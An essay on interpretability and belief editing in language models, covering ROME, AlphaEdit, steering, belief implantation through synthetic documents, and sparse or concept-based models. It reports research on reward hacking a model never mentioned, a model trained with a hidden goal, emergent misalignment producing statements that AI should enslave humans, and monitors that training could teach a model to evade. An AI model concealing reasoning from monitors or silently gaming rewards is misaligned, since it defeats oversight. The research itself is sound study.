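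Even if the neurons were clean, much of the network would still be tangled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition among the neurons, partly because interference would make their computations too noisy. She expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, where the need for compression is much greater. Cammarata has made a good case for trying to read the neurons before training a second network to replace them, but he has not shown that the rest of the network will be as easy to read.

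### Full understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account of how a network works. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that they should. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by adding print statements. Each statement gives a little information, and together they can mislead, whereas a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks that deeper understanding is more likely to apply to future systems, because a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

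Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards this goal. For instance, they can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker tests. He still sees a clear improvement. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it trained to be readable.

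A commenter on Gao's essay argues that people can't fully understand AI models, because the world is very detailed, the models absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Even to be certain of the answer to one question about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. Such structure does exist, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers disable one part.

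The largest teams have moved towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems where it can measure its progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating the model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translators in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

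Lindsey also explains why the work has become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

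*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* keeps the goal of complete understanding but recommends training AI assistants to understand a model on people's behalf. Engineers would then have to decide how far to trust the assistants, a difficulty that invented descriptions already cause.

The better approach depends on what someone needs to know. A monitor that catches some unwanted behaviour is worth running even if nobody fully understands it, and researchers have already used the practical tools to explain specific failures in real models. But these tools cannot show that something is absent. To be sure that a network has no second copy of a belief, or no hidden objective, an engineer would need something close to what Gao wants. Practical tools may also become less reliable if developers train a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, because the model may learn to represent the same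 things in a way that the monitor misses.

### Finding a concept and finding a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked whether any part of a network could be a particular belief. Finding a feature for hotels does not settle the question, because that feature would be active for both "the hotel is open" and "the hotel is closed". A belief would have to be something that distinguishes these claims, that the system acts on, and that persists when the conversation is about something else. A probe that separates true statements from false ones comes closer, but it reads the same direction for every statement. It therefore shows that the network can mark a statement as true, but does not show that each belief has its own place in the network.

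There is now good evidence that a written description of a model's activations can capture specific claims the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the written description of its activations at a single token and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a change in a random direction.

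In another experiment with the same method, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time. That edit might have succeeded just by making "mouse" more likely. The reward edit is harder to explain this way, because it changed what the model took to be rewarded, and the model changed its choice of number accordingly. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, so the result may not generalise, but here the researchers seem to have altered a proposition that the model was acting on.

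The rigged tool is relevant to the Inspector Clouseau case. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which of two stored facts a distributed network had used. Claude could have taken its answer from the tool or from its own calculation, and the attribution graph indicated that it relied more on the calculation. So the question can make sense for a distributed network, at least when both pieces of information are present in its activations.

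Lasting beliefs are harder to read because they have to be in the weights. The nearest evidence comes from the model that had learned about the fictional Oxford study. When the researchers asked it "What is your hidden goal?", descriptions of its activations sometimes mentioned the study by name, although the text used to train the describer contained nothing about it. But the describer had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights held the same knowledge and it might have supplied the name itself. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual flaws in the scoring program but not the program itself. The experiment shows that an investigator can draw out the stored knowledge, but it doesn't show where in the network that knowledge is stored.

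Clark's suggestion that a belief could be a region of activation space therefore looks reasonable for propositions a model is currently using. Testing Ramsey and colleagues' claim about storage requires changing the weights that hold one belief and checking what happens to other beliefs.

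## Can one belief be strengthened or removed without disturbing others?

An example with two facts and two weights shows how editing one fact can change another and how to prevent this. Suppose each fact has a key, which is the list of activations that a question about the fact produces in the network. The network reads a fact by taking the dot product of its key with the network's weights. The first fact's key is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.6, 0.8). With weights of (1, −0.75), reading the first fact gives 1, which means the network has stored it, and reading the second gives 0.

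| Change to the weights | New weights | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| Add 0.5 × (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.75) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6) | (1.5, −1.125) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1.25 × (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding a multiple of the first fact's key, as gradient descent does, also changes the second fact because the two keys overlap. A change along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second key, can strengthen or remove the first fact without changing the second.

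This safe direction disappears if the engineer must also protect a third fact, with the key (0, 1). A safe change would have to be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which is impossible in two dimensions. The first reading always equals (second − 0.8 × third) ÷ 0.6, so it cannot change while the other two stay fixed. The edit that raises the first reading to 1.5 with the smallest total squared error also raises the second by 0.18 and lowers the third by 0.15.

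The same thing happens in any number of dimensions once the protected keys span the whole space, meaning that every possible key is a combination of them. A layer with 10,000 neurons has at most 10,000 independent keys, and a network can store more facts than that by letting their keys overlap. Even when a safe direction exists, the change along it may have to be large. If the overlap between the first two keys were 0.98 instead of 0.6, the safe change would have to be five times as large as the direct one, and a larger change does more harm to any fact the engineer forgot to protect.

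### Editing the weights directly

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated part of a language model as a memory of this kind. Each layer of a transformer contains neurons whose outgoing weights add a vector to the running total that passes between layers. On their account, the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" are the key, and the vector they add carries facts about the Space Needle, such as its location.

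"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used a method called causal tracing to find which layers to edit. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, and added noise to the name so that the model tended not to answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one location at a time and measured how much the probability of that answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the middle layers at the end of the subject's name had a strong effect, most of which came through the neurons rather than attention.

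Their editing method, called ROME, replaces the outgoing weights *W* of one such layer with

*W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>,

where *k* is the subject's key and Λ is the gap between the desired output and the current one, scaled so that the new fact reads correctly. The matrix *C*, which they estimated from Wikipedia text, records how heavily keys in general use each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the change away from the busy directions. In the two-fact example, with *C* calculated from both keys, the formula gives exactly the safe edit.

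Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked each edit on paraphrases of the statement and on neighbours, which are other subjects for whom the old answer is true. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96% of paraphrases. The old answer was still more probable for 75% of neighbours, compared with 78% before editing. After ordinary training of one layer on the new statement, the figures were 88% for paraphrases and 40% for neighbours. A single edit can therefore come close to the isolation that Ramsey and colleagues doubted was possible.

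However, each edit worked in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change which landmark it names for Seattle. An engineer has to make both edits, just as the company that kept a customer's address in two places had to update each copy.

Repeated edits are harder to make without disturbing other beliefs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect existing knowledge by collecting the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and keeping only the part of each proposed change that is perpendicular to all of them. In practice, few directions are perpendicular to every key, so the method also allows changes in directions along which the keys have only small components.

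After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the model preferred the new answer for 99% of AlphaEdit's edits, against 64% of ROME's. But with AlphaEdit, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89% to 68%, on a test where guessing would score about 50%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, not every fact someone might ask about, and it holds only to the extent that the directions really are unused.

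Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures and then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than chance. They suggest that the edits had used up the safe directions. That explanation is incomplete at best, because GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and further edits should not free directions that were already used up. They could not tell whether the recovery was real or came from the evaluation. The damage to Llama 3 8B is clearer, since its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

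### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and editing each fact at several layers. If tracing finds the right place, an edit to a fact should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

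Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. In most layers the correlation between the two was close to zero, and in the layer that ROME normally edits it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, because some layers are good places to edit whatever the fact. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried strengthening facts, by raising the probability of the correct answer, and erasing them, by lowering it. Tracing predicted the success of these edits only slightly better.

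They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all the layers add to the same running total. If that is right, a successful edit does not prove that the old fact was stored in the edited weights, and it may still be stored elsewhere in the model. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct answer about the Space Needle.

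Ramsey and colleagues expected a belief that can change separately to have its own location. In these models, an engineer can often change one answer without knowing where the belief behind it is located. This complicates the philosophical argument and is closer to what Egan allowed for.

### Do the consequences follow?

If the Space Needle moved to Paris, it would be in France, but its height would stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes an edit implies, and a set of tests called RippleEdits. The tests cover logical consequences, questions that combine the new fact with another, other names for the same subject, and facts that should not change.

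*SUIT* (2025) reports results for the AlphaEdit method on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The new fact carried over to other names for the subject every time, but the model got only 21% of the logical consequences right. On questions that required a second fact, it scored 48% on one type and zero on another. It answered only 60% of the questions about independent facts correctly, so the edits may also have disturbed facts that should have stayed the same.

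These percentages need care because the tests count only the edits that took hold, so scores for different methods can be based on different facts. In the comparison in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this left between 18 and 99 edits per condition.

In 2023, the best results on the RippleEdits benchmark came from stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. A model can apparently reason better from a fact in its prompt than from one edited into its weights.

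Removing knowledge also affects related knowledge. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, using about 350,000 questions at varying distances from the target. Every method did the most damage to nearby subjects and less to distant ones. For example, removing virology can make a model worse on allergies. Each method had its own pattern of damage, which was nearly identical in three other models. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the method rather than the model, which would be encouraging, because engineers can improve a method. But the comparison cannot rule out another explanation, that models trained on similar text may be tangled in similar ways.

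An edit can damage facts that have no obvious connection to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts this damage by measuring how entangled the model's representations of 11,427 facts are. Its predictions correlated with the observed ripple effects 62% better, on average, than those of an earlier method. An engineer could use these measurements to choose which facts to protect before making an edit.

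### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with some concept or behaviour and α sets the strength.

In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic gave the public access in May 2024 to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified a single sparse-autoencoder feature, one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affected the model's answers. But amplifying it made the bridge come up everywhere, which is different from making the model surer of one fact about the bridge, and it also caused the model to make a false statement about itself.

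Later work compared steering with simpler ways of getting the same behaviour. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut sparse autoencoders' poor result on *AxBench* (2025). When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering with sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, which uses less computation than ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a narrow set of examples) because it trains only a small addition to the weights. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from picking the wrong feature.

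*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and their side effects on two small Gemma 2 models. The table gives some results for the smaller model on English prompts. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the target concept, how relevant it was to the question, and how fluent it was.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
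|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a learned form of steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering by the average difference between examples | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering could express a concept more strongly than a prompt could, but whenever it did, it also did more harm elsewhere. Yang and colleagues assessed that harm by combining eleven measures of side effects, including tests of mathematics, safety and bias. Larger models might respond differently.

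A steering direction can have many side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and scored the results on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Scores typically changed by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

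Overlap between keys explains all of the interference in the two-fact example, but similarity between steering directions accounted for at most 23% of the side effects, even with the best of several measures. Similarity is also symmetric, while the side effects often were not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. This asymmetry is not necessarily a malfunction, since a thorough answer includes caveats, while an answer full of caveats may cover little else. Still, these results mean that an engineer cannot find a harmless direction just by choosing one perpendicular to the others. Later layers also transform the change that steering makes. By modelling this, Ong and colleagues could predict whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of cases.

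Moderate steering can still be usable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four small models on seven behaviours, looking for the strongest setting that kept the loss of accuracy on three standard tests within a fixed limit. Raj then tested each setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed, and with three points, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests.

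### Teaching a belief through documents

An edit that changes one answer might leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold an implanted belief. They chose 24 false claims, including that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried to implant the claims with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts.

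Some of their tests required the model to use the claim without being asked about it, such as when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In others, the researchers pressured the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from common sense, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

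AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim but did not produce a coherent belief. It was at a slight disadvantage because it swaps one short answer for another, while Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant stories several paragraphs long. Prompted models used the claim in their work but tended to abandon it under pressure. Models trained on documents used most of the claims and kept to them when challenged, but were less reliable with claims that contradict basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text.

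The researchers also looked inside the models, where an ordinary truth probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a smaller model, a stricter probe could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

A deep belief does not always require an elaborate change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues got good results with rank-one updates, the same simple form that ROME uses, as long as they trained on the documents ten times. The variety of the documents mattered more. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as diverse documents for direct questions, but diverse documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere.

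These beliefs also affected answers to questions about other topics. One model learned that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had done extremely well in trials, and then mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a special marker that the model did not learn to produce both reduced such mentions, but neither eliminated them. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found similar effects with 1,320 short texts. The probability that the model gave to a text's key words before training predicted how much the new fact would affect other answers, and two changes to the training procedure reduced this effect by 50–95%.

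### Broad effects of narrow training

Training on a narrow task can change much more than one belief. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

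In a control experiment, the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the broad effect almost disappeared, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the original training strengthened a general disposition to harm the user, a single change that would make all of the bad answers more likely.

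In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. This fits the idea of a shared change, though the failed search does not prove that a narrower solution is impossible.

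### Which changes should follow?

Some spillover is correct because beliefs bear on one another, as Henry's beliefs about the unplugged phone do. In the two-fact example, the rise from 0 to 0.3 could be a sensible guess, like the onion network's guess about gorillas, or a mistake, like its guess about hammers. The numbers are the same either way, so no measure of total spillover can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

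An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which answers should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores implied facts separately from facts that involve independent relations. Several older editing methods failed by that standard. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist, which the edit does not imply.

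It is often unclear how changing one belief should affect others. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year be a different length? Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by describing each false world in detail before they generated any documents. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists the unknown consequences of edits among twelve open problems, and proposes testing edits in a partly synthetic setting. In an invented world, the experimenter decides how the facts depend on each other, and so can calculate how much each belief should change.

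It also helps to compare the edit with a random change of the same size, which shows how much disturbance any interference with the network would cause. A better control keeps the edit but changes what it implies, as Betley and colleagues did with the class on computer security.

The same approach would work for a single belief. Suppose a system believes, like Clouseau, that the village hotel is closed and that the butler is therefore lying. An engineer edits the system to believe that the hotel is open, and it stops calling the butler a liar. To test whether the edit changed only that belief, the engineer can run the original and edited systems on a story where the hotel is irrelevant: the butler claims to have slept at his sister's house, and other evidence shows that he is lying. If the edit still makes the system trust the butler, it has changed something other than the belief about the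 hotel.

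## Can a network be trained to be untangled, and what does it cost?

Editing one belief in a network changes others because they share weights. Researchers can try to prevent this sharing during training, for example by limiting the number of connections or by making the network compute its output from a list of named concepts. Several groups have trained such networks and measured some of what the networks lose.

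### Why data alone is not enough

Suppose a program draws discs, choosing each disc's size and brightness independently, and a network learns from the pictures without any labels. An untangled network would have one unit for size and another for brightness. A tangled network could have one unit for size plus brightness and another for size minus brightness. If size and brightness both follow bell curves with the same spread, their sum and difference also follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The tangled network can then describe the pictures exactly as well as the untangled one, and nothing in the pictures shows which pair of numbers the program used.

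Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this problem is general. Take any two or more independent factors *z* that vary continuously. There are infinitely many reversible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every new factor depends on every old one. The proof reshapes each factor into a bell curve, rotates the set, and reshapes the results back. If a function *g* turns the factors into data, then

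*g*(*z*) = *g*(*f*<sup>−1</sup>(*f*(*z*))),

so the tangled factors can produce the same data through a different function. A method that sees only the data cannot tell the two apart. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time. Random starting weights and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the untangled models without labels.

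The theorem rules out a method that untangles any data without assumptions, but a method can still succeed if its assumptions fit the data. For example, if the data are weighted sums of the factors and at most one factor follows a bell curve, a standard technique called independent component analysis can recover the factors. Labels also help, as do pairs of examples that differ in only one factor.

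The theorem also doesn't imply that untangled networks perform worse. Both descriptions of the discs fit the pictures equally well, so using the readable one doesn't reduce accuracy, though one description may need a larger network than the other. Any loss in performance depends on how a designer gets training to produce the readable description.

### Training with most connections missing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to be readable. They trained the models on Python code and kept most of the weights at exactly zero, which built in the assumption that each step of a computation needs only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

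Training begins with every weight available. After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training until it reaches the target number. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The program also limits the activations, so that at most about one in four is nonzero wherever the limit applies.

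A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many channels or serve many unrelated functions. Because the model's own connections are sparse, researchers can study its computation directly, without using a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to produce a sparse description of the finished model.

The researchers measured capability by the model's loss on ordinary code. For interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave every neuron, and every channel that a layer reads or writes, an on-off switch. Switching a part off freezes it at its average activation, so it no longer carries information about the current input. They then trained only the switches to minimise

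task loss + *c* × number of parts left on,

where *c* sets the price of keeping a part. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the number of nonzero weights left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, and a lower score is better.

### A circuit that closes a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One sparse model chooses the correct closing mark using 12 parts and 9 connections.

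The first layer contains two useful neurons. One, a detector, is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other, a classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, attention brings this information to the end of the text by computing a weighted average over earlier tokens. Each token has a key, which affects its weight in the average, and a value, which is what it contributes. The detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value.

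Suppose, for example, there are ten tokens, and the opening mark gets a score of 5 while the others get 0. Attention raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the opening mark receives *e*<sup>5</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>5</sup> + 9), or 94% of the weight. Suppose also that its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and that the other tokens' values are close to zero. The weighted average is then about 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark. A positive average raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative average raises the score of the single closing mark.

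This circuit still did the task when Gao and colleagues switched off everything else. When they removed the circuits for their tasks from otherwise intact models, performance collapsed. The two central neurons and two central attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections, including the 9, so a person could inspect every one. But some parts of the circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code.

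Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. If that explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where two are needed. The full model did make this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite one. Dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all their weights nonzero) of similar capability also failed on long lists, so the circuit helped the researchers find a weakness in models they could not interpret directly.

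### The price in numbers

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. If the total number of weights stays fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both.

A wider model can do better partly because the pattern of connections also holds information. Choosing one position out of 1,000 for a connection takes about 10 bits, in addition to the bits for the weight's value. A wider network has more positions to choose from and fewer connections per neuron.

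This improvement has not carried over to large models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that as a challenge. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Training for longer on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it didn't solve the readability problem.

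Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading systems, and that training a readable frontier model from scratch this way is infeasible. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. They would rather build a series of readable models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, and look for the same circuits in larger systems.

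They also tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that convert activations between the two. They changed the channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

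OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and developing more efficient training methods. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes the first approach, rewriting the weights of trained models as sparse factors, in models with up to 27 billion weights.

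### Does the small circuit belong to the model?

Pruning can produce a circuit that the full model does not use, because choosing which parts to switch off is a kind of training. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks.

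Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that did a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods", the next word had to be "when", and after the same opening with a boy's name, it had to be "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but pruning should not have been able to find one that small.

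Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they nearly always failed when the names had the same gender.

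Drori set the switched-off parts to zero, not to their averages, and suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. The OpenAI circuits used averages, so the criticism may apply less strongly to them. The bracket circuit also has better evidence behind it than its small size, because predictions based on it matched mistakes that the unpruned model later made. Drori points out that the results count against the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

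### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then had a language model use those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

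To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply, and called the share repaired in that case the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

If restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs 90% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repairs 5%, the score is 0.90. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that succeed by covering almost all of the text.

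The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules reliably passed across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

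The two models trained on stories are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of weights that were readable was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

That percentage depends partly on the method. The rules mostly concern a token and its neighbours, so they would miss a weight that matters only when the text is about a person. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule also explains only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

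An accurate rule predicts the side effects of an edit. After the weight associated with *import* and *from* was deleted, restoring it at those words repaired all of the measured damage, and restoring it elsewhere repaired none. Deleting that weight is close to the isolated change that Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network could not allow. However, the deletion removes only a small learned pattern of Python syntax, which is very different from a belief about a hotel.

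### Models that work through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts and then bases its answer on them. A model for identifying birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape before it names the species. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that strict versions often lose accuracy because the list leaves out something the task needs. Later versions add an unlabelled channel for the missing information.

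Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights from Guide Labs, is the largest example here. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used a trained labeller to mark where they occur in about 11 billion passages. Just before the model scores possible next tokens, it divides its activations into three parts:

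*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The first part, *k*, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second, *u*, does the same for the concepts that the model learned without labels, of which there are about three times as many. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the other two miss. The final scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. A reader could see, for example, how much a concept for contracts raised the score of "hereby".

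Steerling's average on standard tests came within about 10% of that of similar open models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The concept layer accounts for only 4% of its weights. These figures suggest that the concepts reduce performance only slightly, but the models also differ in other ways. Steerling fills in hidden words in blocks, while most language models write from left to right, and its training data also differed. Changing one ordinary setting, the share of words hidden during training, raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 28% to 42%. Because such choices can matter this much, a 10% gap between models is weak evidence of how much the concepts themselves affect performance.

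Smaller paired models, with and without the concept layer, give a cleaner comparison. Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow, and that the concepts became easier to read in larger models. But in a model with 10 million weights, the concept layer made up about 89% of them. The smallest concept models were therefore unusually inefficient, which makes later improvement look steeper than it is.

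Steerling is also less readable than its list of concepts suggests. The named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the contributions to its scores, so the named ones alone accounted for less. The researchers tried removing the remaining 12% or so, but the model lost too much capability. Late in the main training run, the named and unnamed parts began to carry overlapping information. Everything before the concept layer is an ordinary transformer, so the model can still arrive at "contract" through tangled computation.

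### Specialised experts and sharper neurons

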